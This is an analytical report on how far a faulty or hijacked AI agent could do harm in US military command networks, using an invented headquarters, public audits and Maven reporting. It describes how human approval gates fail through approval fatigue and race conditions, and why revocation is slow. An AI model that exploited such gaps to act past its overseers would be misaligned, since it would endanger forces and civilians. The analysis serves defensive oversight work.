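| Logistics | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Partner portal | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Track picture | 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Air tasking planner | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Artillery fires | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Air defence | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 51 | | 18.3 | 32.7 |

The worst case is 51, the expected harm is 18.3, and the largest single consequence is 10, in air defence. All the weights and probabilities are invented, based only on the pattern of the agent's rights and gates. Nothing checks what the agent reads, so weather, imagery and personnel get a probability of 1. Logistics gets 0.5 because a false fuel level takes hours to do damage, and staff might catch half of such entries. The air tasking planner gets 0.1, which assumes one attentive officer and is close to the rate at which the West Point cadets accepted wrong advice.

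The last column shows the effect of a less attentive officer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests click approve by reflex. If the officer let nine bad plans in ten through, both values of 0.1 would rise to 0.9, and expected harm would rise 79 percent to 32.7. The worst case would still be 51, and an audit of permissions would find nothing new, because nobody would have added an account or a connection.

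The approval gate can also fail. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source toolkits for building agents. Five can pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause stopped only the branch of work that requested it, so another action from the same step went ahead while the person was still deciding. In Khan's tests, leading models produced plans that could trigger this flaw up to 14 percent of the time, although on more realistic customer-service tasks they made their changes one at a time and the flaw did not appear. If the air tasking planner had this flaw, the guns could receive their no-fire order while the officer was still reading the air plan, and rejecting the plan would come too late to stop the order.

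Expected harm, as defined here, assumes that the agent has failed and tries something harmful in every system it can reach. This assumption fits a thorough attacker better than a single wrong fuel figure, which affects one row. To compare the agent with other risks, an assessor would also need the chance that it fails. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the US Federal Reserve, include that chance in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* by adapting a formula that banks use for loans. A bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan it would lose and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius, meaning the records, accounts or systems within its scope. They include permissions that are dormant in ordinary use because an attacker would activate them. The table covers effective reach as well as granted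 reach for the same reason.

### A budget that shrinks as agents hand over work

Software can also cap an agent's blast radius while it works. In the *Bounded Agents* scheme, Muruaga gives every resource a value between 0 and 1. By default, 40 percent of the value depends on how many people and systems the resource affects, 40 percent on how hard it is to undo damage to it, and 20 percent on how sensitive its data is. His illustrative values range from 0.14 for one person's calendar entry to 0.88 for a company's main database.

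Each session starts with a budget, and every action reduces that budget by the value of the resource it touches. When the agent delegates work to a second agent, the second agent gets narrower permissions and a budget ceiling no higher than the first agent's (70 percent of it by default).

Agent i has permitted resources Rᵢ, a ceiling Bᵢ and past spending Cᵢ. Its maximal blast radius is every resource in Rᵢ whose value is at most Bᵢ − Cᵢ. A delegate's radius never exceeds its parent's, because the delegate's permissions are a subset of the parent's, its ceiling is no higher and its recorded spending, which it inherits, is no lower. It therefore has no more left to spend, and the parent could have touched anything the delegate can. The same argument applies at every further handover.

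Dividing the headquarters' weights by ten gives suitable values. Suppose the planning agent starts with a budget of 1 and reads the imagery archive, which uses 0.2. It has 0.8 left, enough to touch the track picture but not the air tasking planner. A delegate with a ceiling of 0.7 inherits the 0.2 already used and has 0.5 left, so someone who hijacked it could not alter the track picture.

The agent needs a large enough budget to do its job. Reading weather, imagery and logistics and then drafting an air plan uses 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.6, but the agent could instead use that budget to alter the track picture twice.

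Several of the theorem's assumptions would also fail in a command network. The theorem covers only granted reach, meaning the resources an agent has permission to use. It therefore leaves out the planner's automatic update to the artillery system and the advice that officers retype into air defence, though artillery and air defence are two of the three most heavily weighted systems in the table. The scheme also needs every organisation in a chain to assign the same value to a given system, which separate commands and allies might not do.

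The proof compares an agent with its own parent and does not cover several delegates working at once. If the planning agent with 0.8 left had two delegates with 0.5 each, together they could spend 1.0. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that narrowing permissions cannot settle which of two delegates may use the last unit of a budget. A shared ledger can settle this. *FactGate* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access to data, makes all the delegates of one task draw on the same account, but a separately approved task has its own. Two officers who each started a planning agent would therefore have two budgets.

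A shared ledger also depends on communications that an enemy will try to cut. In Zhu and Wang's example, two agents split a budget for two payments. Agent B makes its payment. Agent A sends its own, but the reply is lost, so the controller treats A as failed and refunds its share. B spends the refund, and then A's original payment goes through, making three payments on a budget for two. Zhu and Wang propose keeping an uncertain action on the account until there is proof that it did not happen. They also show that units cut off from one another can keep spending safely only if someone has divided the budget among them in advance, so staff would have to guess before a battle how much each headquarters would need.

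Muruaga's design blocks every action if the agent cannot reach the audit record store. This is sensible in an office, but in a headquarters it would let an enemy disable the agent by jamming one link. The design also assumes that attackers cannot compromise the servers that enforce the rules, which are an obvious target for a hostile state. The theorem is still useful because it ensures that delegation does not quietly widen permissions. But it limits each agent only relative to its parent, so a parent with excessive access can pass much of that access on.

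### Where the weights could come from

Armed forces have methods for deciding which systems matter most. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2015) uses the term "cyber key terrain" for the network assets that military missions depend on. In Crown Jewels Analysis, a method from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, analysts list a mission's objectives, the tasks that support them, the functions those tasks need, and the equipment and software behind each function. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) describes how experts rate each dependency on a four-level scale: total mission failure, significant degradation, partial loss with a workaround, and negligible loss. Software then simulates the failure of one or more assets and traces the effects up to the mission. In an example about electricity supply, the failure of a single gateway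 between two networks stops staff monitoring distribution, which could make the supply less safe.

These methods estimate what a mission loses when an asset stops working, but an AI component can do its worst damage through systems that are working normally. If the track picture went blank, everyone would know, and staff could fall back on radio reports, so the outage might count as a partial loss with a workaround. If the picture showed a false hostile aircraft, the air defence crew might fire. Analysts could reuse the map of dependencies but would have to ask the experts what would follow if a system ran normally with false contents, or if an enemy read it.

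Each kind of analysis also reduces the work needed for the other. RAND's *Cyber Mission Thread Analysis*, written for the US Air Force, describes assessing every system for every mission as impractical, so it starts with the mission and works down to the systems that support it. A reach calculation starts with the agent and excludes the systems it cannot affect, so the headquarters' experts would need to rate only nine of its 12 systems.

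### What the numbers can hide

The most basic objection is that the weights are judgements. A scale from 1 to 10 implies that ten leaked forecasts are as bad as one disaster in air defence, which few officers would accept. If air defence had a weight of 1,000, expected harm would rise to 67.8, and that one row would supply about three-quarters of it. Nagaraj and Lee reject any fixed exchange rate between different kinds of harm, because it "hides a value judgement inside a constant". *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* instead leaves severity out and measures how far apart an agent's resources are, but this counts reading a file and deleting it as the same.

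Weights are still useful for decisions that do not depend on their exact values. Suppose the headquarters can make only one improvement. Cutting the shared login would put the personnel system out of the component's reach and reduce expected harm by 3.0 points. A check that lowered the track picture's probability from 0.5 to 0.1 would reduce it by 3.2. Raising the weight of personnel from 3 to 4 would reverse the order, so the score is not a sound basis for choosing between them. Keeping approvals careful, however, prevents 14.4 points of expected harm, and would still prevent more than either improvement if the weights for air tasking and artillery were halved.

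A second difficulty is that the failures are not independent, which affects the chance of a catastrophe. If failures in air tasking, artillery and air defence were independent, all three would happen together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. If the same false track misled every approver, the chance could be as high as one in 20. The expected harm is the same in both cases if each probability is right, because averages add up however the events are related.

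Testing each gate separately could also make the probabilities too low. Suppose the agent manages to falsify the track picture half the time, and the officer passes 10 percent of bad air plans when the picture is accurate and 60 percent when it is false. The true probability that the officer passes a bad plan is then 0.35, and expected harm is 22.8, not 18.3. Nagaraj and Lee expect a similar pattern with attackers, because a capable attacker will suppress logs and race the people repairing the damage, making detection least likely when the harm is greatest.

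Expected harm also hides rare disasters. In the table, weather contributes twice as much as air defence, so an officer who fixed the biggest contributors first would deal with the risk of leaked forecasts before the risk from missiles. Reporting the largest single consequence partly fixes this, but it doesn't show how many systems come close to that maximum.

Nagaraj and Lee would replace the single number with a set of acceptable combinations of safeguards, including limits that no benefit elsewhere can offset. They prove that detection and repair cannot satisfy a strict limit on irreversible harm, however much an organisation spends on them, so the organisation has to make the harmful action impossible. Their proof assumes that reviewers cannot intercept the action, which is true of the imagery archive, where a leak takes seconds, but not of the air plan, which an officer sees before any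 aircraft leaves. The headquarters could therefore rely on a review gate for air tasking, if the gate works, but the only sure protection for its most sensitive images is to keep them where the agent cannot read them.

People will game any number their superiors use as a target. A programme office could merge air tasking and artillery into one system with a weight of 9, which would cut the worst case from 51 to 42 without removing any connections. It could also require approval for each weather reading and claim a probability of 0.1, which would lower the reported expected harm by 0.9 points. But the officer would then face many more requests, and if they began to approve air plans routinely as a result, the real expected harm would rise by 14.4 points. Someone outside the programme should therefore set the list of systems and the weights, and test the gates.

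A profile deals with most of these objections better than a score. It would include the three summaries, the rows behind them, a range for each probability, and a list of the irreversible harms. However, it may not rank two designs, because one may have the lower worst case and the other the lower expected harm. A commander would then have to decide which matters more. That decision belongs to the commander, and a single score would hide it in the choice of weights. A score is most useful for tracking one network over time, with the weights and the list of systems held constant.

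### Collecting the data

The calculation requires the exported permissions, test results and logs that an audit collects, the routes between networks, and a list of the data links that accept updates automatically. Operations officers have to supply the weights. The probabilities are hardest to obtain. A log of approvals would give the number of rejections, but a low number could mean that the agent is reliable or that the officers are not reading the plans. To find out which, testers could plant known errors in draft plans on a copy of the system and count how many the officers approve.

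No single office has all of this. Kertzner and colleagues warn that often no individual or organisation fully understands what depends on an asset. The programme office has the best technical access, but it also has an interest in a low score. Authorising officials such as Chiulli, who wrote the memo on the Army's NGC2 prototype, are more independent but usually judge one system at a time. The combatant command that uses the agent is probably the best candidate, because its officers know the consequences of a wrong order. A federally funded research centre could provide technical help, and the Inspector General could check a sample of the rows.

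Classification splits the map between people who cannot see one another's parts. Suppose the headquarters' main network sent track data to a more secret network, which used it to prepare target lists and sent those back. An analyst on the main network would see data leave and lists arrive, without knowing that the data affects the lists. Analysts on each network could make a table of which incoming feeds can influence which outgoing ones, and a small, fully cleared team could join the tables without learning what happens inside either network. The finished map would show an enemy where to attack, so at most the totals could be made public.

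The map also goes out of date quickly. RAND describes its method as simple enough to finish within a few months. Suppose a map has 20 arrows and each has an independent 2 percent chance of changing in any week. The chance that all 20 are still correct after 12 weeks is 0.98²⁴⁰, or less than 1 percent. The weights change much more slowly, because the importance of air defence does not depend on the latest software release. Officers could review the weights once a year while software redrew the arrows after every update.

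### Time to revoke

The table counts one harmful action in each system, but a faulty agent keeps acting until someone cuts it off. A profile should therefore include the time to revoke, which runs from the decision to withdraw the agent's access until nothing the agent started can still take effect.

Stopping the agent's program may not stop other programs from acting on its earlier requests. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a controller that cancels a task, withdraws the agent's credential and confirms that its program has ended. But a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a program elsewhere acts on it. In the headquarters, that message might be a request to send a convoy. Shutting down the other program may not be a good solution, since it could also be doing legitimate work for others.

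They propose that every receiving system refuse new work under the withdrawn authority and account for anything already on its way. If any evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and the controller must not treat the lack of a reply as success. Units out of radio contact would often produce that result, so a truthful entry in the profile might be "four minutes for connected systems, unknown for the rest". Some effects outlast any revocation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a stored copy can survive the loss of access to its source, so allies would keep any images the agent had already posted for them.

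Credentials that expire automatically can cap the delay. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent's credentials lapse unless its parent regularly proves that it is still running. With a five-minute interval, an agent that nobody could contact would lose access after about five minutes. Jamming would also disable agents that were working properly, so a commander would have to choose between a short interval that limits a rogue agent and a long one that keeps a useful agent running.

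The headquarters can measure its time to revoke by holding drills. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for managing agents, recommends recording when each revocation happened, how long it took to spread, what the agent did before the revocation reached it and what exposure remained. The proposed system would also alert staff if a revocation exceeded its declared limit.

The profile should also state how long the staff would need to restore the agent's functions by other means. Vincent reported that the Pentagon was still replacing Claude on classified networks after more than six months. Officers who expect to lose their planning tools for that long will hesitate to cut off an agent they only suspect, and the agent will keep its access while they decide.

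## How much of the US command network is joined up

To run these calculations on a real network, an assessor would need to know which US command systems exchange data and in which direction. No public document lists these connections. Officials, auditors and reporters offer partial evidence, but their figures count four different things: data feeds, which bring information into a platform; users, who have accounts on it; funding, which shows what the Pentagon plans to connect; and tasking links, which carry orders from one system to the unit, sensor or weapon that will act on them. A platform can have many feeds, many users and a lot of funding but few tasking links. It needs only a feed to show a commander where an artillery battery is, but to order the battery to fire, it needs a tasking link, and the battery's own system has to accept the order.

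### Three official claims

The Pentagon first promoted CJADC2 as connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter". Taken literally, that would require 500,000 links to join 1,000 sensors to 500 weapons, while connecting each one to a shared platform would take 1,500. Needing fewer links is much of the appeal of an integration layer, but every sensor and weapon still needs an interface the platform can use. GAO found that proprietary designs and non-standard data connections often prevent this. A senior Air Force official told its auditors that people now largely regard the original aim as unrealistic and unhelpful.

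GAO describes the current aim as connecting "selected" US assets. The team that coordinates CJADC2 has said in briefings that the concept has no single end state, so nobody can say what share of it the Pentagon has achieved. The older, broader goal still appears in descriptions of the project. In August 2026, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* described the goal as a network linking all of the military's sensors, data, weapons and decision-makers.

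In his May 2026 testimony, Stanley made the second claim, that MSS provides a "single-pane-of-glass" for decision-makers at every level. This is a software industry term for one screen that shows information from many systems. The claim is about viewing information, and Stanley supported it with a user count. The two-way data connections he named belonged to a different platform, the War Data Platform, and linked it to GATES, which handles air cargo and passengers, and TRAC2ES, which arranges the movement of patients. He also described projects to break down the barriers between military and intelligence data, which fall under separate parts of US law, so those barriers evidently still existed.

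The third claim is about retired software. Stanley said in September 2026 that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that staff used to analyse data. In March he had said instead that MSS fused the eight or nine systems that decision-makers had to look at every day into one display. Unlike replaced systems, fused ones may still be running underneath, with their own owners deciding what they will accept. Ten systems are also few compared with the "hundreds of critical systems" that GAO says the Pentagon would have to link for full command and control in a contested battle, although they may have been the ones that targeting staff used most.

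Later that month, Stanley told another conference that the Pentagon was very good at tactical uses of data. "What we're not good at is understanding the entire data architecture," he said, according to Harper, and he gave supply chains as an example of what the Pentagon still had to integrate. This admission deserves more weight than his other statements, because an official promoting a platform has little reason to understate what it can do.

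### Separate projects at the commands

GAO's April 2025 audit is the broadest outside check on these claims. Between December 2022 and April 2025, its auditors read classified and unclassified plans and interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands. These sources are better evidence of how the Pentagon organised the work than of which interfaces were running on a given day.

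GAO's main finding was that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding investment in CJADC2 or measuring progress. The coordinating team had written a strategy, an implementation plan, campaign plans and several technical designs. Even so, officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2, and those at Indo-Pacific Command asked for guidance on which capabilities to prioritize. GAO listed examples of what the commands were building in the meantime.

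| Command | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Central | Collaborative Partner Environment | Share information securely with allies |
| Indo-Pacific | Joint Fires Network | Keep a shared picture of targets; plan and execute strikes across services |
| European | Mission Partner Environment | Share data with allies |
| Northern | AI-based decision support system | Display the battle; anticipate and respond to threats |
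| Space | Joint Communications System | Combine data from certain space systems |
| Special Operations | Mission Command Systems/Common Operational Picture | Show special forces operations worldwide |
| Transportation | Logistics data dashboard | Show transport and logistics data |
| Strategic | Global Data Integration | Supply data, analytics and communications to other commands |

Only the Joint Fires Network's description mentions executing strikes. The others describe showing or sharing information, so the list is mostly evidence about feeds. It also omits the services' own efforts, including the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System and the Navy's Project Overmatch.

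GAO found cases where projects run separately by different commands exchanged data. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had held 12 experiments, about one every three months, in which it joined existing systems on working networks with live data. Central Command said that methods from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. GAO complained that such lessons did not spread. Officials also told GAO that there would be no single data repository or integration layer across the whole department.

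Classification rules keep systems separate even when engineers could connect them. Command data is often highly classified because it reveals where forces are, and GAO called overly restrictive classification a significant hindrance. One database critical to the US security partnership with Britain and Australia is marked as closed to foreigners, so neither ally can see it. The services can classify their own data but lack the authority to arrange its transfer between classification levels, and the coordinating team told GAO that such problems were outside its responsibility.

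In October 2026, the Pentagon began a pilot that uses AI to manage classification. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the memo behind the pilot blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction". Better labelling could remove some barriers to moving data between networks, but it would not by itself give anyone the authority to move it.

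GAO recommended that the Pentagon set up a framework, share lessons from the experiments, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations and partly agreed with the first, arguing that its process for managing related investments as a portfolio would supply what GAO wanted. In February 2026, GAO still listed all three as open, meaning it had not confirmed that the Pentagon had carried them out, though work may have been under way.

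The audit may also be out of date. A month after it came out, MSS had about 20,000 users, a fifth of the later figure, so some commands that worked separately in 2025 may now share a platform. The lack of a measure of integration is a more lasting problem, because growth in users doesn't measure how much of the network is connected.

### Links with allies

The Pentagon's 2022 strategy set a standard for allies in which, ideally, every approved partner could access, view and act on data from every other partner's command systems. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) examined this part of the strategy, one of five, and found that the United States did not meet the standard because it was still sharing classified information through multiple bilateral networks. The public version covers the number of networks but has little about what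 crosses them, because the Pentagon blacked out many passages.

The Air Force is developing the intended replacement, the Secret and Below Releasable Environment (SABRE), which would give commands and allies chat, email, file sharing, voice and video calls. These tools can carry an order, but someone at the other end would have to read it and act on it, so the link would be human-carried. Central Command and Indo-Pacific Command were each building their own single interface to the partner networks in their regions.

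SABRE had no defined finishing point. Programme staff said it was software, bought in a way that made a clear point of full capability unlikely. Evaluators saw it work in a 2024 demonstration, but without criteria they could not determine how far it would serve the larger goal. The Pentagon planned to protect each item of data by its label instead of guarding only the edge of the network, but it had no standard for labelling data on partner networks. Until March 2025, it also had no standard way to assess the risk of this approach, so commanders applied their own criteria.

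The Pentagon approved a risk assessment method during the evaluation, and the DoD Inspector General closed its recommendation on that issue. Officials accepted the other two recommendations, on labels and on SABRE's standards, but both were still open when the evaluation came out in July 2025. The Air Force expected to finish its part the following month.

Some of the separation is outside American control. GAO points out that the United States may have data-sharing agreements with two countries that have none with each other, in which case the commands cannot put both in the same network. A coalition of the United States and 10 other countries contains 55 pairs, 45 of which do not include the United States. Those 45 pairs have to reach their own agreements, or someone has to build a network that shows each country only what it may see.

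NATO has gone further with its own version of MSS, which reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June, according to NATO (2026). That announcement is about whether the platform works, and does not establish that the American version can send orders to it. A NATO official also stressed secure sharing that respects national sovereignty.

### The Army's slow part

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), whose first prototype prompted the 2025 security memo, is the largest piece of the Army's contribution. GAO's *Army Modernization* (August 2026) describes four layers of NGC2: applications for soldiers, a common data source that feeds them, computers and storage, and the radios and satellite links that carry the data. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps with all four layers by the end of fiscal year 2032, in September 2032.

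GAO found that the Army could not properly judge whether it would meet that date, because it had no schedule showing which units would get the equipment in each year after 2027. By the end of fiscal 2027, the Army plans to have equipped the 4th and 7th Infantry Divisions and I Corps, and to have returned to the 25th Infantry Division, which started with a partial version. Even if all four then have the complete system, 11 of the 15 units would remain for the following five years. Officials based their estimate of annual costs on equipping two units a year. At that rate, one unit would still be waiting in 2032.

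The Army also had no estimate of the project's total cost. Its budget request for fiscal 2026 was about $3.3 billion, and the 4th Infantry Division alone accounts for over $1 billion in equipment, software and licences. Radios, satellite equipment, computers and storage took up 89 percent of the request, while the data layer, which is meant to join the applications, took 4 percent. That small share does not show neglect, because software usually costs less than hardware. But spending is a poor guide to how well systems share data, since the Army could spend most of the money and still have applications that cannot use each other's data.

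A contract's headline value can also be misleading. *Anduril Lands Up to $1.8B Army NGC2 Fielding Contract* (McMiler, 2026) reports that the October award moves the data layer from a division prototype to corps-level use, but that the base period is worth $162.8 million, or 9 percent of the maximum.

Tests provide better evidence. An Army evaluation that GAO cites found that NGC2 could integrate data with joint and multinational partners during an exercise in January and February 2026. The radios and satellite links performed well but were not tested at full capacity. Later tests were to examine how well the data layer works when communications are weak or cut off. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations for a detailed schedule and a full cost estimate.

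### Where Maven has joined things up

The strongest evidence of integration comes from Central Command, whose 2024 version of MSS had 179 data sources, according to a figure CSIS took from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. But data feeds alone do not make a command system. Advana, a Pentagon data store built largely for business and financial analysis, draws on 437 systems and directs no troops. Perez reported that an audit found Advana lacked several required controls on its connections to those systems, so a count of working feeds does not show that they are properly managed.

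The pace of US strikes in the 2026 war in Iran is indirect evidence of integration, since it also depends on aircraft, munitions and how many targets planners had ready. Harper reports that US forces took 38 days to strike the 13,000 targets Stanley counted, an average of about 340 a day. To keep that up, staff in Central Command must have had a dependable way to get from a detection to an order. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports more than 2,000 targets struck in the first 96 hours. US forces struck about half of those on the first day, roughly three times the later pace, so a list prepared before the war may explain part of that total.

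It is also the record of one command, in a war that had the Pentagon's full attention. When Palantir won the first MSS contract in 2024, it initially covered five combatant commands. All 11 now use the platform, but to varying degrees. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports that a Transportation Command spokesperson called MSS one of several tools the command relies on. *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Coast Guard was still pursuing the platform in late November.

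Access to MSS can spread quickly. The Marine Corps' earlier licence covered only certain units and only the military's secret-level network. From 1 October 2026, every command, including the reserves, could have accounts on any network its members are allowed to use. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed source as saying this would give the service "unfettered access" to the unclassified, secret and top secret versions, but the order limits each person to the networks they already have permission to use. It also leaves the networks separate. A marine with accounts on all three can view three versions of MSS, but information may still need a controlled gateway, or a person, to move it between them.

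About 5,500 marines used MSS in the month before an August training summit, roughly 3 percent of a service with some 170,000 people on active duty. The new licence raises the number who could use it, so eligible accounts will soon far outnumber regular users. A smaller change may be better evidence of integration. Terrill reports that the Marines replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, which carries the reports into the platform.

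### The order to make Maven permanent

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make MSS a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is a formally approved acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. His memo's almost two dozen instructions included moving management of MSS from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and placing its contracts under an existing Army agreement with Palantir. He also allowed officials to change the timetable if the move would disrupt service to troops.

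Program-of-record status describes how a system is funded and who is accountable for it. Feinberg argued that the status would fund "enterprise-wide integration", which implies that much of the integration was still to come. The fiscal 2027 budget request included more than $1.5 billion to widen access to MSS, or $2.3 billion with the Joint Fires Network, by CSIS's count. DefenseScoop quotes a 2024 Palantir press release saying that the broader Project Maven had become a program of record in 2023, so the 2026 order applies to the platform itself. Permanent funding can also sustain systems that aren't shared. Stanley, whose office took over the work, told Congress in May that older programs of record had been "stove-piped" and often delivered tools that were obsolete on arrival.

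The outcome of the order is unclear. In August, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options". Harper mentioned the order again in an account of a conference on 22 September, eight days before the deadline, but did not say whether officials had carried it out. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced the result since. The platform kept spreading, as the Marine Corps licence shows, so a missed deadline would affect the security of its funding more than its growth.

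In August, DefenseScoop also asked how far integration across the commands had progressed and whether all of them could use the latest technology through MSS. The official did not directly answer either question, but listed the programmes that support the commands. Sources told the publication that the Pentagon had disclosed little about moving from "fragmented deployments" to wider use. The official's response leaves outsiders without a current official figure to compare with the older audits. It is weak evidence that the work is going badly, because the department had already refused in the spring to discuss MSS, citing operational security.

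### The missing count of orders

None of these figures includes tasking links, which an assessor needs most to judge how far a bad order could travel. The nearest public evidence is the strike workflow in MSS, but public accounts do not explain what happens after a user orders a strike. Software might deliver the order directly to the unit, or someone there might read it and type it into another system. The strike would go ahead in both cases, but only direct delivery would be a tasking link that runs entirely through software.

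Other examples are scattered, such as the howitzer fire that soldiers directed through the NGC2 prototype. GAO describes the Joint Fires Network as a prototype on its way to becoming a program of record. The Missile Defense Agency has long had a system that joins separate defences so they can together protect a larger area and take on more missiles at once. Specialised systems like this were built for a single mission. CJADC2 has the harder aim of sending orders between services and to allies, and the public record includes demonstrations of this but no totals.

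A useful count would list, for each kind of order, the system that sends it, the unit that receives it, whether software or a person carries it, and who must approve it. In the invented headquarters, the planning agent could cause orders to go out through only two of the 12 connected systems. A real command that reports hundreds of feeds might have only a dozen kinds of order that travel by software, or it might have far more, and the published figures don't show which.

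The Pentagon could keep the rows secret and publish a total for each command, or give Congress the full list in a classified report. GAO's recommendation for a way to track progress towards CJADC2 is still open, and the count would fit naturally into it. GAO's auditors read classified plans during their 2025 audit, so an outside body could check the numbers even if the rows stay secret.

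## Do separate systems keep an AI's reach small?

The patchy state of US integration supports a reassuring argument about AI in command networks:

1. An AI can affect only the systems it has a connection to.
2. Many command systems are still separate.
3. The systems that matter most are among the separate ones.
4. The AI's real reach is therefore well below its stated reach.

The argument that separate systems keep an AI's reach small uses "connection" in two senses. An AI affects only what it is connected to, provided that connections include the people who pass its output on. But people who call systems separate usually mean that no software joins them. The "swivel chair" analysts in GAO's audit retype data from one system into another, so errors can still pass between systems that have no software link.

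### What people carry across the gaps

According to CSIS, analysts before Maven Smart System (MSS) might have had to consult printouts from terminals in different places. A false report could have travelled between those terminals on paper, even though a network diagram would have shown them as separate.

In the invented headquarters, the interface between submarine operations and the other systems is planned but not built. Suppose the submarine staff print the track picture every six hours and copy it onto their own chart. If the planning agent puts a false ship on the track picture and someone corrects it an hour later, there is a one-in-six chance that a printout falls within that hour and the false ship gets onto the submarine chart, whereas a software link would have passed it on every time.

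However, the paper chart does not receive the correction either, so a false ship printed on it stays there for six hours, until the next printout. On average, the submarine staff see the false ship for 1/6 × 6 hours, or one hour, the same as through a software link. The delay makes errors rarer but longer-lasting. The average falls only if somebody telephones with the correction or a person looks at the printout and doubts it.

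Someone defending the argument could reply that copying by hand is slower than software, and that the person copying sees each item and can refuse. Slowness helps most when the harm depends on volume. An officer retyping one record a minute would need almost a week without sleep to move 10,000 of them, and would surely question the task, but could enter a single false track in a minute. Gaps between systems therefore protect better against bulk theft than against a single well-chosen false record. The officer's view of each item also helps less after the event, because the receiving system's log may show only the officer's name and not the AI that supplied the information.

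How often people refuse depends on how long they have to think. Officials at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps told GAO that their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in one operation, and that more advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. Working around the clock, a team would have about 26 minutes per target at the lower rate and 17 seconds at the higher. The team could still refuse targets at the higher rate, but would have little time to find a reason to. A commander who wanted 5,000 targets a day would also want software to replace any remaining retyping.

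If routine copying counts as a connection, though a weaker one, then an AI can affect only what it is connected to. But fewer systems are separate under that definition.

### How few links it takes

Connecting 12 systems directly to one another would take 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 links, while connecting each of them to a hub takes 12. An auditor checking the hub arrangement for direct links between the systems would find none, yet software on the hub could move data between any two systems.

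An AI's reach also depends on which way data flows. If all 12 systems send data to the hub and only three accept data back, an AI on the hub can read data from 12 systems but write to three. Everyone who looks at the hub's screen can also carry its information elsewhere, even if no system accepts its data.

The best reply is that no single hub serves the whole network. GAO says rules may restrict data at each classification level to certain networks, and officials told its auditors that transfers between levels cause some of the largest delays in sharing data. Classification also affects which AI is present, because few language models have been available on the classified networks where MSS runs. A more realistic drawing would have several hubs. The table shows what happens if the 12 systems sit on three networks of four, assuming every link carries data both ways.

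| Arrangement | Links | Systems an AI on the first hub can reach |
|---|---|---|
| One hub for all 12 systems | 12 | 12 |
| Three hubs with no link between them | 12 | 4 |
| Three hubs, with a gateway between the first and second | 13 | 8 |
| Three hubs, with another gateway between the second and third | 14 | 12 |

Splitting the hub cuts the AI's reach by two-thirds, so the classification barrier is valuable. But adding two gateways brings the number of systems it can reach back to the original total. Real gateways have checks, so an assessor should give a system behind a gateway a lower probability of harm than a system on the AI's own network. Some of those checks may rely on AI, as in the MSS feature that releases intelligence to partner networks.

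Classification rules, like copying by hand, are better at preventing leaks than at stopping false information from moving to a more secret network. They are designed to keep secrets from people who lack clearance. A false track on an unclassified map reveals no secrets, so sending it to a classified network breaks no disclosure rule.

Field units that lose contact with headquarters are also beyond the hub's reach. GAO (2026) warned that a gap in the Army's planning puts at risk the secure, reliable communications that soldiers need when they are spread over vast distances. A platoon out of radio contact cannot receive a bad order, or the cancellation of one it already has. If the platoon gets false coordinates at 10:00 and loses its link at 10:05, headquarters may discover the mistake at 10:20 and have no way to tell the platoon.

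Systems that exchange no data may still depend on the same cables, radios and routers. In *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026), Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's cyber defence command, described an infantryman in a firefight whose radio depends on the wider network. An agent that changed the network's configuration in a way Stanton did not understand might cut that soldier off, which he called "an unacceptable risk". In the headquarters, an agent that managed the main network's routers might be able to silence 11 systems without an account on any of them.

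*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command has let AI agents work inside the Army's portion of the defence network after training them in a sandbox. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that human operators check the agents' work, that none had yet strayed, and that the command intends to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". The agents have narrow roles and are closely supervised, but keeping systems separate offers little protection against an agent that manages the network underneath them.

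### Which systems came first

Engineers connected targeting systems first. According to Defense One, MSS began as a way to connect intelligence with operations, and supply, readiness and budget data are only now being added. This order makes military sense, since saving a few minutes matters more in a strike than in a budget review. But it means that half-finished integration can leave fewer than half of the important systems outside, so a count of unconnected systems can make an AI's reach look smaller than it is.

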